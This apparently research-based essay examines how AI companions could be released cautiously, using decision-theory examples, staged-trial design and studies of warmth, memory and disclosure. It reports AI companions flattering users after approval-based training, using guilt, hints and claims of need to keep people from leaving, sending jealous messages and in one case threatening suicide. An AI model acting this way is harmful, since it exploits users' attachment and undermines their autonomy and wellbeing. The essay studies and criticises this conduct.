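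Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, objects that when these conditions hold, the decision is easy and other rules would usually give the same answer. He is right about the pleading, but some developers do send messages that lure people back, so the easy answer is still worth stating. *There is no core to precaution* objects to Gardiner more broadly, arguing that no single decision rule captures what precaution involves.

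Steel's own version has three parts. First, uncertainty must not be a reason for inaction against serious threats, which rules out any method that delays action until precise probabilities are available. Second, the decision-maker fills in a template: if a harm is this serious and the evidence for it is this strong, take this precaution. Third, the precaution must be proportionate. The completed template must not also rule out the precaution itself, and among the precautions that pass this test, less burdensome ones are preferable.

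Steel answers Sunstein with a test of consistency. A rule banning any product that might contribute to deaths fails the test, because a ban on AI companions might contribute to deaths too. A better rule would require developers to remove a system's encouragement of self-harm if transcripts show it. Such transcripts exist, and nobody has comparable evidence that removing the behaviour leads to deaths, so this rule is consistent. It also takes much less away from users than a ban would.

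A review of Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that his approach counts harm more than once. Steel would let scientists lean towards caution when they assess the evidence, and then have regulators apply a cautious rule to the scientists' findings. A developer can avoid this by asking its researchers for their best estimates, with the range of error, and adding caution only when it decides whether to release. The reviewer also finds "irreversible" too vague, because Steel seems to mean damage from which recovery takes a long time. It isn't obvious, for example, whether the term covers harm to a teenager who spends three years talking mainly to an AI companion but has caught up with her friends by 25.

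Much of the argument about precaution is about who has the burden of proof. Whoever has it loses while the evidence remains unclear, and evidence about long-term effects will remain unclear for years. Developers could be given the burden but held to a standard lower than certainty. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal to share the burden, under which opponents must produce some evidence of serious or irreversible harm and proponents must supply information to get approval.

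That division suits AI companions, because outsiders have case reports and a few transcripts while developers have the logs. The standard of evidence could also rise with the number of people exposed. Admitting 2,000 adults who know the long-term effects are uncertain should require much less evidence than admitting ten million people.

### Choosing without agreed probabilities

Whether a company releases an AI companion can depend heavily on the decision rule it uses. Suppose the companion will turn out to be beneficial, neutral or harmful overall, and the company scores each outcome by its effect on users, ignoring its own revenue.

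| Option | Beneficial | Neutral | Harmful | Expected value, hopeful team | Expected value, worried team | Worst payoff | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | +10 | 0 | −30 | 3 | −5 | −30 | 30 |
| Limited staged release | +4 | 0 | −6 | 1.8 | −0.2 | −6 | 6 |
| No release | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

To find an option's expected value, the company multiplies each payoff by its probability and adds the results. A hopeful team of researchers gives the three outcomes probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Full release then has an expected value of (0.6 × 10) + (0.3 × 0) + (0.1 × −30) = 3, the highest of the three options. A more worried team estimates the probabilities at 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. With those estimates, full release has an expected value of −5 and staged release −0.2, so the company should hold back.

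Expected value is easiest to justify when someone makes many similar decisions with known odds, as an insurer does, because gains and losses even out. The company has one launch and no agreed odds. If both teams keep the probability of a neutral result at 0.3, full release has the highest expected value when the probability of harm is below 0.14. Staged release is best between 0.14 and 0.28, and not releasing is best above 0.28. The company cannot tell from any existing study which range it is in.

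One suggestion is to treat all outcomes as equally likely when nobody knows the odds. The philosopher Greg Bognar argued that doing this and then choosing the option with the highest expected value gives the same results as Gardiner's principle in the cases it covers. In the example, this method favours no release, since full release scores about −6.7 and staged release about −0.7. But the result can change with how the company lists the outcomes, even if it learns nothing new about the companion. If it lists two kinds of benefit separately, comfort and practice in social skills, each with the payoffs in the "beneficial" column, there are four equally likely outcomes. Staged release then scores +0.5 and becomes the best option.

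Maximin compares only the worst payoffs, so it needs no probabilities. Here those payoffs are −30, −6 and 0, so the company holds back. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) distinguishes two grounds for choosing this way. One is a dislike of unknown odds. The other, which the paper prefers, is that worse outcomes deserve extra weight even when the odds are known. Once researchers have measured the odds, someone who objected only to not knowing them should relax, but someone who gives extra weight to bad outcomes may remain cautious.

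The drawback of maximin is that only the worst case counts. A company following it would not release the companion even if the possible benefit were 1,000 points and the possible harm a hundredth of a point.

Minimax regret takes missed benefits into account. An option's regret is the gap between its payoff and the best payoff available in the same circumstances, and the rule is to choose the option whose greatest regret is smallest. Holding the companion back has a regret of 10 points if the companion turns out to be beneficial, and releasing it to everyone has a regret of 30 if it turns out to be harmful. Staged release has a regret of 6 in either case, so a company following the rule chooses it.

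This rule has a strange feature too. Removing an option the company had already rejected can change its choice, and it is hard to see why it should. Suppose the company was going to choose staged release, and a regulator then forbids full release. The best available payoff from a beneficial companion falls to 4, so the greatest regret from holding back falls from 10 to 4, while that of staged release stays at 6. Under the rule, the company should now hold back.

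Philosophers have proposed both maximin and minimax regret as readings of the precautionary principle. As Steel points out, a principle can't consist of two rules that contradict each other. The company may do better to ask how much it would gain by finding out more about the effects.

A team that knew the outcome for certain before deciding would release the companion to everyone if it was beneficial and otherwise hold it back, losing nothing. On the hopeful team's probabilities, the expected value of doing this is 0.6 × 10 = 6 points, compared with 3 for its best choice without the information, so perfect information is worth 3 points. For the worried team, it is worth 0.4 × 10 − 0 = 4 points. The worried team gains more because it would otherwise have held back a companion with a 40% chance of doing good.

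These figures are upper limits, since no real trial gives perfect information. A trial is also worth nothing to a developer that would make the same release decision whatever the results.

### Recall is not a free exit

Withdrawing an AI companion hurts the people who love it. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports that some users grieve even over a personality update. This weakens the argument that a company can release a companion first because it can always withdraw it if it proves harmful.

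To include this loss in the example, suppose it covers two years, and the company knows by the end of the first whether the companion is beneficial, neutral or harmful. If the companion is beneficial, everyone gets it in the second year, for another 10 points. If it is harmful, the company withdraws it. When withdrawal itself loses no points, the hopeful team should still prefer full release, which scores (0.6 × 20) − (0.1 × 30) = 9. Starting with a limited group scores (0.6 × 14) − (0.1 × 6) = 7.8.

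Now suppose withdrawing a harmful companion lowers users' payoff by 20 points after a full release and by 4 after a limited one. Withdrawal is still better than letting the harm continue for another year, but for the hopeful team full release falls to 7, while the limited start falls only to 7.4. The worried team's figures are −7 and +2.6. Both teams should now begin with a limited group, even though they still disagree about the probabilities. Other invented payoffs could reverse this result, as could a first year in which the company learned nothing. Still, the example shows why the loss from withdrawal and the chance to learn both favour starting small.

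*How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) found that companionship sometimes forms after just a few exchanges. Even professional testers may become attached. The New York Times reports that when OpenAI gave outside testers early access to a more expressive voice for ChatGPT, some told it "I'll miss you" as the testing ended.

Caution therefore does the least harm before anyone has used the companion. Someone who never had it may remain lonely, which is serious, but they don't also lose something they had come to rely on. Sunstein is right that people can overrate losses relative to the status quo. But a company that released a companion and then took it away would cause an additional harm, the grief of the people who had become attached to it.

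### Release as an experiment

In 1980, the philosopher David Collingridge described how the makers of a new technology can change it easily but don't yet know its effects. By the time they do, so many people depend on it that change is difficult. People take years to become dependent on most technologies, but users of an AI companion may become attached in weeks.

Van de Poel's response is to introduce such technologies gradually and learn from each step. He derives sixteen conditions from four principles of medical ethics:

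| Principle | Conditions | What they could mean for the new companion |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | Use other reasonable ways to learn about the risks first; monitor while protecting privacy; be able and willing to adapt or stop; contain risks; scale up deliberately; stay flexible; avoid undermining resilience | Simulations and short trials before launch, then small groups and a design that the company can still change |
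| Doing good | Have reason to expect social benefits; make clear who is responsible for what | Evidence of relief from loneliness, and a named person who can halt the expansion |
| Respecting autonomy | Inform people; get approval from a democratically legitimate body; give people influence over the experiment; let them withdraw | A plain statement that nobody knows the long-term effects, and an easy way to leave |
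| Justice | Exclude vulnerable people, protect them further or make sure they particularly benefit; share risks and benefits fairly; reverse harm or compensate for it | Extra support for people at high risk, and money set aside for those who come to harm |

Van de Poel treats the conditions as obligations that stronger moral reasons can override. A company that decides on its own to launch fails the condition of democratic approval, however good its monitoring is. It might still have an adequate moral case for launching, but it would have to explain which reasons outweigh that failure.

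He doesn't make individual informed consent the main test, partly because the information people would need may not exist yet. Companion users are easy to identify, unlike everyone who might live near a nuclear accident, so the developer can ask for their consent, but it can't easily ask everyone else the product affects. If Colin joined the experiment and rang his sister half as often, some of the harm would fall on her, though she never agreed to take part.

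Medical research ethics adds a test called equipoise. In an influential 1987 article, the bioethicist Benjamin Freedman argued that researchers may assign patients to different treatments by chance when the expert community disagrees about which is better, even if an individual doctor has a hunch. Experts do seem to disagree about AI companions. Linthicum (2026), in *AI Companions*, treats their net effect as an open empirical question, after a Stanford workshop with universities, charities and the main AI companies.

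Equipoise can hold for one group or feature but not another. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) says the risks of companions will probably vary with the user, the purpose and the software's design. Researchers could ethically assign consenting adults to a warmer or cooler voice, but not suicidal users to a version that handles crises badly. People with a history of psychosis are a harder case, since some psychiatrists already think chatbots are risky for them. Under van de Poel's conditions, they could stay out of the first group or join with added protection, such as regular contact with a clinician.

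The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's code for research on people, has two further rules that a developer could borrow. Researchers should normally test a treatment against the best proven alternative. A companion might relieve loneliness better than doing nothing but less than texting a fellow student, which relieved loneliness in the trial at the University of British Columbia. Sponsors should also plan for participants' access to the treatment after the trial. For a companion, that means deciding before anyone joins the study who may keep using it afterward.

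Simulation can reveal some problems without exposing anyone to them. *Long-Term Simulation Exposes Cognitive-Developmental Risks in AI Companions* (2026) describes a test called TSJ, in which a system talks with simulated users over a long period while a program updates each user's psychological state. The researchers tested six models with users at four stages of development, from age 3 to 29, and with three kinds of psychological vulnerability. Some risks appeared only after repeated interaction, so short tests could make a system look safer than it was. The method is good for finding replies that get worse over time, but it can't establish how a real child would react to them, because the simulated child's reactions come from the researchers' own model.

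### The steps of a staged release

The company first writes down what it will count as harm. It might measure loneliness on a standard scale and time spent with other people, and list severe events, such as suicide attempts, that it will investigate one by one. It should register these choices with an outside body before launch so that it can't switch to a more flattering measure later. It shouldn't judge harm by how much people like the product, since OpenAI's users liked the sycophantic update.

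Next, the company decides how many people to admit first. Suppose 4,000 adults apply and the company admits half of them by lottery, asking the rest to wait a year. The lottery shares out limited places fairly. It also creates a randomised trial among people who want the product, which isn't possible in trials that assign everyone a chatbot. If a fifth of each group drops out, 1,600 remain in each, just enough for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations (SD) in loneliness. Some people on the waiting list will use a rival's companion, which will make any effect look smaller.

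If none of the 2,000 people admitted suffers a particular severe harm, the rule of three implies that expanding to 20,000 could still bring 30 cases over the same length of time, while expanding to 4,000 could bring six. In general, after a stage with no cases, a stage *k* times as large could bring roughly 3*k* cases. A company worried about severe harm should therefore double or triple its numbers at first instead of multiplying them by ten. For harms that also happen to people who don't use companions, it needs to compare the rate among users with the rate among people on the waiting list, and examine each case.

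The company also fixes the review dates in advance. Because attachment can form quickly, the first review should come within about a month, with others at six and twelve months to look for slower effects. If the second group joins six months after the first, a problem that takes nine months to appear will show up in the first group when the second is only in month three. The company gets less warning if it keeps changing the companion, because nobody will have used the new features for long. A company whose product already has millions of users can still introduce a new voice or memory feature in stages like this.

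Finally, the company writes a stopping rule, which might be to admit nobody new if, at any review, people using the companion are lonelier than those on the waiting list by at least 0.06 SD. With 1,600 people in each group, a harmless companion would have less than a 5% chance of triggering the rule at any one review, and one that raised loneliness by 0.1 SD would have about an 87% chance. Over three reviews, the risk of a false alarm could reach about 13%. Medical researchers usually tighten their thresholds to allow for repeated checks, but this company has reason to tolerate more false alarms, because a false alarm only delays the next group, while missing a real harm exposes that group to it.

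The rule should also cover current users. Since sudden withdrawal would hurt them, the company should normally stop accepting new users and try to fix the companion before withdrawing it, unless its replies are putting people in immediate danger. The people who apply the rule should have no stake in the launch. OpenAI knew about both its testers' doubts and its users' approval when it chose to launch in April 2025.

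## Choosing design features that affect attachment

A company that releases a companion in stages still has to decide how warm it sounds, how much it remembers, and what it says when someone logs off. These choices affect how attached people become, and the company can change them much more easily than it can withdraw a product people already love. The best evidence comes from Kirk and colleagues, who varied how strongly a single model encouraged users to bond with it.

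### A month with warmer and colder models

Each layer of a language model turns text into long lists of numbers. Kirk and colleagues controlled their model's behaviour by adding or subtracting an extra list, called a steering vector, at one layer. They trained the vector on about 16,000 pairs of replies, in which one reply invited a bond and the other avoided it. Adding the vector makes replies that invite a bond more likely, and subtracting it makes them less likely. Halving the vector halves the strength of the steering.

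Written instructions would have been simpler than steering, but users can override them. When the researchers simulated a user asking for a different style halfway through a conversation, models following written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking. The steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point, though at a slightly stronger setting than the trial used.

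The trial's five versions ranged from a full dose subtracted to a full dose added. 2,028 UK adults signed up for four weeks of conversations, and another 1,506 took part in a single session and answered more questions about a month later. Comparing the two groups helps show which effects need repeated use, although the researchers didn't randomly assign people to the groups.

At first, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people had tired of the relationship-seeking versions and grown to like the others. They didn't rate the relationship-seeking versions as significantly more helpful.

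Attachment grew while this appeal faded. Each week, participants rated how sad they were that their conversations had finished, which the researchers call separation distress. This distress averaged 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions. It rose over the month with every version, and faster with the warmer ones, even as people felt less understood. Most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access, so a longer trial might have shown a different pattern.

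Attachment peaked at half the full dose of warmth. The warmest version was less appealing and produced less attachment, perhaps because people found so much emotion from a machine off-putting. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the median model released in 2025 was equivalent to about 0.28 of a full dose, so making a typical model somewhat warmer would probably increase attachment.

People's emotional and social health didn't improve to match. The relationship-seeking versions slightly improved mood right after a conversation, but this benefit shrank over the month. The difference in emotional health between warm and cold versions was 0.00 SD (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05), which is good evidence against a large average effect in either direction over four weeks. For social health, the interval was −0.02 to 0.10 SD, so a small benefit is possible.

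People who discussed emotional topics finished with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, but about the same as people who took part in only one session. Talking about feelings for a month may therefore have done no direct harm, but taken the place of something more beneficial.

### Wanting it more and liking it less

Averages can't show whether the same people were tiring of the model and becoming attached to it. Kirk and colleagues therefore estimated trends in how much each participant liked the model and how sad they were when the week's conversations ended. In 23% of participants, liking fell while sadness rose, which the researchers treat as a sign that dependency may be forming.

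They then calculated the number needed to harm (NNH):

NNH = 1 ÷ (share showing the pattern in the exposed group − share in the comparison group)

The number needed to harm (NNH) was 23, meaning one additional person showed the pattern for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one. The published odds ratio implies that roughly 25% of people with relationship-seeking versions showed the pattern, against 21% with relationship-avoiding ones. The NNH fell to 11 when the researchers compared people who discussed emotional topics with a relationship-seeking version to people who discussed politics with a relationship-avoiding one, which implies roughly 27% against 18%. Among a million users, an NNH of 23 means about 43,000 additional people, and an NNH of 11 means about 91,000.

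This is a pattern of behaviour, not a diagnosis. Someone fits it if their liking falls slightly and their sadness rises slightly, and about a fifth of the people with cold versions also fitted it. The figures for a million users also assume that those users resemble the participants and that the alternative is a deliberately cold model, so a company that makes an ordinary assistant slightly less warm should not expect to prevent 43,000 cases.

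### How training for approval produces flattery

A developer can unintentionally produce a system that encourages users to become attached to it. In a common training method, a model writes replies, the developer scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The score can combine, for example, accuracy, safety and whether users liked the reply.

Suppose Colin complains to an AI system that his sister is selfish because she never rings. One possible reply gently points out that he has stopped ringing her, and another agrees with him. Reviewers give the honest reply 8 out of 10 for quality and the agreeable one 5, while users give them 4 and 9 for likeability. If quality makes up 80% of the total score and likeability 20%, the honest reply scores higher, by 7.2 to 5.8. If the two count equally, the agreeable reply scores higher, by 7 to 6. Equal weighting therefore trains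 the model to flatter Colin, even though nobody told it to.

The flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025 seems to have had a similar cause. OpenAI reported that the update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), admitted that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

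Kirk and colleagues found that people liked a relationship-seeking model less after twenty conversations than after the first, which is why this timing matters.

People also enjoy some kinds of flattery. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) distinguishes excitement, which people tend to view favourably, from obsequiousness, which they don't. A developer that waits for complaints will therefore mostly hear about obsequiousness, even though excitement can also increase reliance. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 young adults who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions. One told her companion that she gave up easily when things got hard, and it replied that retreating was "actually a very smart thing to do". She came to trust it more and asked for its judgement more often.

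Developers can keep using ratings but ask the same people again after several weeks, give those later answers more weight, and refuse to release a model that fails a sycophancy test even if users like it. After withdrawing the update, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when its tests with users looked good.

### Warmth

One objection to reducing warmth is that a cold system fails people who need comfort, and there is good evidence for it. The friendliest and most empathetic chatbot in De Freitas's experiments relieved loneliness the most. If Colin wrote about his mother's death at one in the morning and received a list of bereavement services, he might reasonably feel worse. Kirk and colleagues also let participants say goodbye to their model at the end of the month. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt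 more negative towards it afterwards, compared with between 2.0% and 3.5% for the other versions.

But warmth may make a system less reliable when someone is most upset. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) retrained five models to sound warmer. The share of wrong answers rose by 7.4 percentage points on average, and by 11.9 points when the user's message expressed sadness. Some of the questions were medical. If Colin asked a warm model about sleeping tablets when he was sad, it might be especially likely to give him a wrong answer.

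Researchers dispute whether warmth itself causes these errors. In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) retrained models on ordinary conversations without changing their tone. This often did as much damage as warm retraining. They mainly blame the mismatch between the training conversations and the test questions. However, Ibrahim and colleagues had also retrained three of their models on cold versions of the same conversations, and those models mostly kept their accuracy.

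The evidence that warmth encourages agreement is more consistent. In Kirk and colleagues' tests, a measure of sycophancy rose from 37% to 89% between the coldest and warmest settings, a somewhat wider range than the trial used. All three of Shi and colleagues' models did worse on a test of honesty when trained to be warm everywhere than when trained to vary their tone, even when the training material was matched to the tests. The evidence justifies moderate confidence that constant warmth makes models too agreeable, but only low confidence that it makes them worse at answering factual questions.

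A developer can answer the objection about coldness by fitting the tone to the situation. Shi and colleagues trained models to be warm when giving emotional support, professional about medicine, and firm when a user insisted on a mistaken opinion. This reduced sycophancy, but on one test their best version of a small Llama model still gave sycophantic answers about 90% of the time.

A system can also be warm towards Colin without claiming feelings of its own. It can acknowledge that losing a mother is terrible without adding that it has been thinking about him all day. Kirk and colleagues' steering vector changed sympathy, humour, self-disclosure and simulated emotion at once, so their results can't show which of these makes people attached. A trial could separate the effects of sympathy and claims of feeling by comparing four versions of a system, one with both, one with neither and one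 with each alone. Until someone runs that trial, keeping the sympathy and dropping the claims is a reasonable bet, because sympathy seems to be what relieves loneliness.

### Memory

Memory spares people from repeating themselves, and it can also feel like care. In *Before Bringing It Up*, Guo, He and Quan (2026) interviewed eight users about what their AI companions remembered. One user was pleased when a companion asked whether a batch of jasmine had dried. But the companion also registered the user's low mood one day and asked "are you okay?" two days later, when the user was happily singing karaoke.

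There is little evidence so far that memory greatly strengthens attachment. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, memory had mostly null effects, even though participants clearly noticed when the model remembered earlier chats. It did make the model seem slightly more like a friend. But the trial lasted only a month, and a system that has stored five years of Colin's life might affect him differently.

Memory creates other risks. OpenAI saw it worsen sycophancy in some cases. Losing it can also hurt users. Vidler and Middleweek (2026), in *Companion AI and Ethical Design*, studied posts about faults in early versions of Replika and concluded that these faults, including lost progress, were emotionally hard on users. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companions, recommends giving users control over memory and letting them move their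 data to another product, which would make it easier to leave one they no longer like.

Users should be able to inspect, correct, delete and export what a system has stored. Deciding when the system should bring up a memory is harder. Guo and colleagues propose checking whether the memory is still accurate, whether the user has closed the subject, and whether it adds anything to the present conversation. The system then ignores the memory, uses it to shape the reply without mentioning it, mentions it, or asks first. Language models used as judges rated the resulting replies better overall, but the researchers haven't yet tested them on users.

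### Claims of feeling

Some people value a companion that seems to have a life like theirs. One autistic participant in Chen and Hiniker's study felt understood by a companion that claimed to be autistic too, and thought the $40 he paid was worth it.

The danger is greatest when a companion claims to need the user. De Freitas argues that a companion's simulated distress triggers the urge to look after someone. Leaving then means abandoning someone who seems to be suffering, as well as giving up a source of comfort. Chen and Hiniker describe a student who told his companion he was tired of studying. It asked whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved, and he began to reassure it. Another participant's companion threatened to kill itself if she left. A user had created that character, but the company running the app could still have blocked the threat.

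Such claims may also change what people believe about AI in general. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, participants who used a relationship-seeking version for a month rated AI as about 5 points more likely, on a 100-point scale, to be truly conscious than those who used a relationship-avoiding version. A single session had no significant effect on this belief.

There is only weak evidence that users are harmed when an AI system claims that it truly exists as a person or will suffer without them. The evidence comes mostly from 16 people, some of whom the researchers approached because they had posted about their relationships online. But the duty of honesty doesn't depend on evidence of harm, so a developer has no good grounds for letting its system make these claims. It can still allow characters to have feelings within a story the user has chosen, as long as the characters don't use those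 feelings to stop the user from leaving.

### Unprompted messages

A message that Colin didn't ask for could help him, for example by reminding him of a doctor's appointment or checking on him on the anniversary of his mother's death. It could also interrupt an evening with his sister. One woman in Chen and Hiniker's study was visiting her real boyfriend's city when her AI companion sent notifications asking why she was with someone else and adding, "I could be better."

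Only a few interviews bear directly on unprompted messages, so confidence about their effect on attachment is low. Kirk and colleagues' participants talked to the model at set times, so their results don't show what happens when the system starts the conversation. A developer can still avoid most of the risk, and give up little, by leaving unprompted messages off until the user asks for them. Users can choose what the messages are for and when they arrive, and the developer can rule out messages in which the system says it is lonely or jealous.

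### Farewells

People often say goodbye to AI systems, and it seems to matter to them. At the end of Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial, 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to a model whose servers were about to shut down. A kind reply to a farewell is easy to give and may be comforting.

Many AI companions respond to a goodbye by trying to keep the user talking. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) audited six popular apps, collecting 200 replies from each. A language model played the user, exchanged four messages with a companion and then said goodbye. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies were manipulative, with rates ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth, a well-being app called Flourish, produced none. Because the conversations were short, the manipulation can't have depended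 on a long relationship.

The researchers then tested the tactics on 1,161 American adults, who chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then had to say goodbye. Each person received one of six replies and could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people each read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The neutral goodbye was worded more plainly in this experiment.

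| Reply to the farewell | Average time stayed (seconds) | Average messages sent | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm, in words | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving too soon | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Says that it needs the user | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

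All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the neutral one. Curiosity helped to explain the effect of the hint, and anger helped to explain why people sent more messages after all five. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. In about three-quarters of the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, people said again that they wanted to leave. Many remained polite while trying to do so.

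The hint delayed people's departure the most but didn't make them significantly more eager to quit the app, so companies can't rely on unhappy customers to warn them about it. A second experiment, with 1,160 people, found the same effect after conversations of 5 and 15 minutes, so we can have high confidence that the hint delays departure. But the average delay was under a minute and a half, and nobody has shown that such delays cause lasting harm.

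Users lose nothing they enjoy when developers remove these tactics, so there is little reason to keep them. A companion should accept a farewell and stop, unless the user has been talking about suicide, because "goodbye" may then be a sign of danger. Developers should also look at how replies end earlier in the conversation. Chen and Hiniker's participants described companions that ended every turn with another question, which left no natural place to stop.

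### Engagement targets

If a company tests six farewells and keeps whichever holds people longest, it will choose the hint, which increases the time people stay sixfold, according to the figures above. This can happen without anyone at the company intending to manipulate people. Setting a target for minutes spent or messages sent can lead to manipulative notifications, questions and flattery in the same way.

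Time spent with a companion is a poor measure of benefit. In the farewell experiments, people stayed longer without enjoying themselves more, and in Kirk and colleagues' trial, attachment grew while appeal declined. These results support high confidence that engagement can rise without any gain to users. Companies still have good reasons to measure use. People who abandon a companion after two days are probably getting little from it, and a company without returning customers can't keep the service open for those who rely on it.

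How far commercial targets explain the apps' behavior is less certain. Flourish, a public benefit corporation that sold no premium extras at the time, used no manipulative farewells. But Chai carried advertising and sold extras, and it had a much lower rate of manipulative farewells than Replika, which the audit doesn't list among the apps with advertising. The way a company makes money doesn't determine how often its app uses these farewells.

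The duty of loyalty gives developers a reason to act before the effects of attachment are known. They should not reward a model in training for keeping people talking, or choose which version of a feature to release based on how long people spend using it. They could instead ask people a month later whether the time was well spent, and whether they would have preferred to use the system less. Time spent is still worth recording as a warning sign, especially when someone's use keeps rising while their ratings fall.

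## Informing users and the people close to them

Developers can remove manipulative replies to a user's goodbye without asking anyone, but many people want warmth and memory from an AI system, and nobody knows how years of either will affect them. Developers could tell users that the effects are unknown and let them choose. In medical ethics, consent is valid only if a competent person has the relevant information, understands it and decides freely. All three conditions are harder to meet when people are agreeing to a relationship that deepens a little each week.

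### Consent to a relationship that deepens

Colin agreed to use a program that would help him write a letter. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, argue that emotional use of general-purpose assistants typically begins this way, as a by-product of some other task. Even people who use companions can't always foresee how the relationship will develop. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants was discussing a topic with her companion when it wrote an essay on the subject and added a line thanking "my human partner". She asked what that meant, the companion asked whether she would be willing, and she said yes. Nothing she had read at sign-up could have told her that an essay would lead to this.

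Users may also overestimate how much psychological help a chatbot can give. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* calls this a "therapeutic misconception" and attributes it to simulated empathy. Words like "compassionate" in a product's description can encourage it.

People can consent to unknown effects. Volunteers in the first human trial of a drug do so when researchers tell them plainly that nobody knows how people will react to it. But the wording matters, since a developer could truthfully claim that its AI companion has "no known long-term harms" because nobody has used it for long, and many readers would take this to mean it is safe.

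Drug volunteers can also leave a trial if they feel unwell, but leaving a companion gets harder as attachment grows. After an exam, another of Chen and Hiniker's participants decided to delete her companion because she no longer needed its support, but she said their farewell conversation "made me second-guess everything."

Using an AI may also change what people want. In the four-week MIT and OpenAI trial of ChatGPT, participants said at the start and end whether they would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI. Shi, Fang and colleagues report that among people assigned to personal topics, preference for humans fell by 10.3% and preference for AI rose by 11.6%. Neither changed much among those assigned to non-personal topics. Because the researchers assigned topics at random, this is fairly good evidence that the personal conversations caused the shift, although people may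 not act on the preferences they state. Colin can therefore refuse most freely on the first day, but that is also when he knows least. By the fifth month he knows much more, but refusing would mean losing a confidant, and his months of use may have influenced his judgement.

### What a developer can honestly disclose

Users need to know that the system is an AI, who controls it, how the company earns money, what happens to their data, that the service may change or close, and that its long-term effects are unknown. Data needs the most explanation because people may confide in an AI companion as they would in a friend. A friend is separate from the company that carries the messages, but an AI companion is also a way for the company that runs it to collect data.

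For *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?*, Chiu and Foote (2026) interviewed 15 users of companion apps, who generally knew that the company had their data and held some things back. One man shared only secrets in the "medium range". But many described revealing more over time, and many felt uncertain or powerless about what the company did with their data. Higley (2026) writes in *How to signal chatbots aren't human* that companion platforms lack the legal confidentiality protections that therapists have. Lange notes that Character.AI's terms have given the company perpetual and irrevocable rights over what users write, including intimate disclosures, even after they delete their accounts.

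A company that sells a companion by subscription might show new users something like this:

> **Before you start**
>
> This is an AI system. It may sound as if it cares about you, but its words are not evidence that it feels anything. Our company decides how it behaves. You pay us monthly, so we earn more the longer you stay. We store your conversations, and trained staff may read some of them to check for safety problems. We don't sell them or use them for advertising. They don't have the legal protection of talks with a therapist, and a court could order us to hand them over. You can download or delete them at any time. We may change this service or close it. We will give you 60 days' notice unless there is an urgent safety or legal reason. Many people feel better after talking to an AI. But in some studies lasting a few weeks, people who used AI became lonelier or saw less of others. Nobody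 knows what years of use will do.

Every promise in the notice has to be true, so a company with terms like Character.AI's would have to change those terms or write a much less reassuring paragraph about data. The company would also have to mention that a buyer might acquire the conversations if it went bankrupt.

The notice's line about feelings deliberately makes a claim only about the system's words, to avoid the dispute over whether AI systems are conscious or feel emotion. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) goes further and recommends telling users that the AI has no subjective consciousness or felt emotion. Most experts would probably accept that about current systems, but some philosophers consider the question open.

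### Reminders that the system isn't human

Some people want AI systems to remind users throughout a conversation that they are talking to an AI. An opinion article in Undark (2025) calls for frequent reminders instead of a single disclosure, and Psychiatric Times recommends that chatbots regularly tell users "I'm not human". According to Bhat, the mental health chatbot Woebot did this often. Some US states now require reminders.

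The public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in a February 2026 opinion paper that reminding people a chatbot isn't human may be useless or even harmful. According to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, they cite several studies in which people became strongly attached while knowing that their companion wasn't human. People may even confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't judge them. A reminder could then encourage them to reveal more, which tends to deepen attachment. It could also sadden someone who has nobody else. In the worst case, the researchers fear, a suicidal user might want to leave this reality to join the chatbot, a wish that one young person who died expressed in a final message.

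The claim that knowledge doesn't prevent attachment has good support, but the evidence that reminders do harm is weak. The paper makes an argument and doesn't report a trial. The young person's message shows that someone can have this wish, but not that a reminder causes it. *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) describes an experiment in which people revealed more when they believed the chatbot was a person, which counts somewhat against the claim about confiding. But the experiment didn't test reminders on people who already knew the chatbot wasn't a person.

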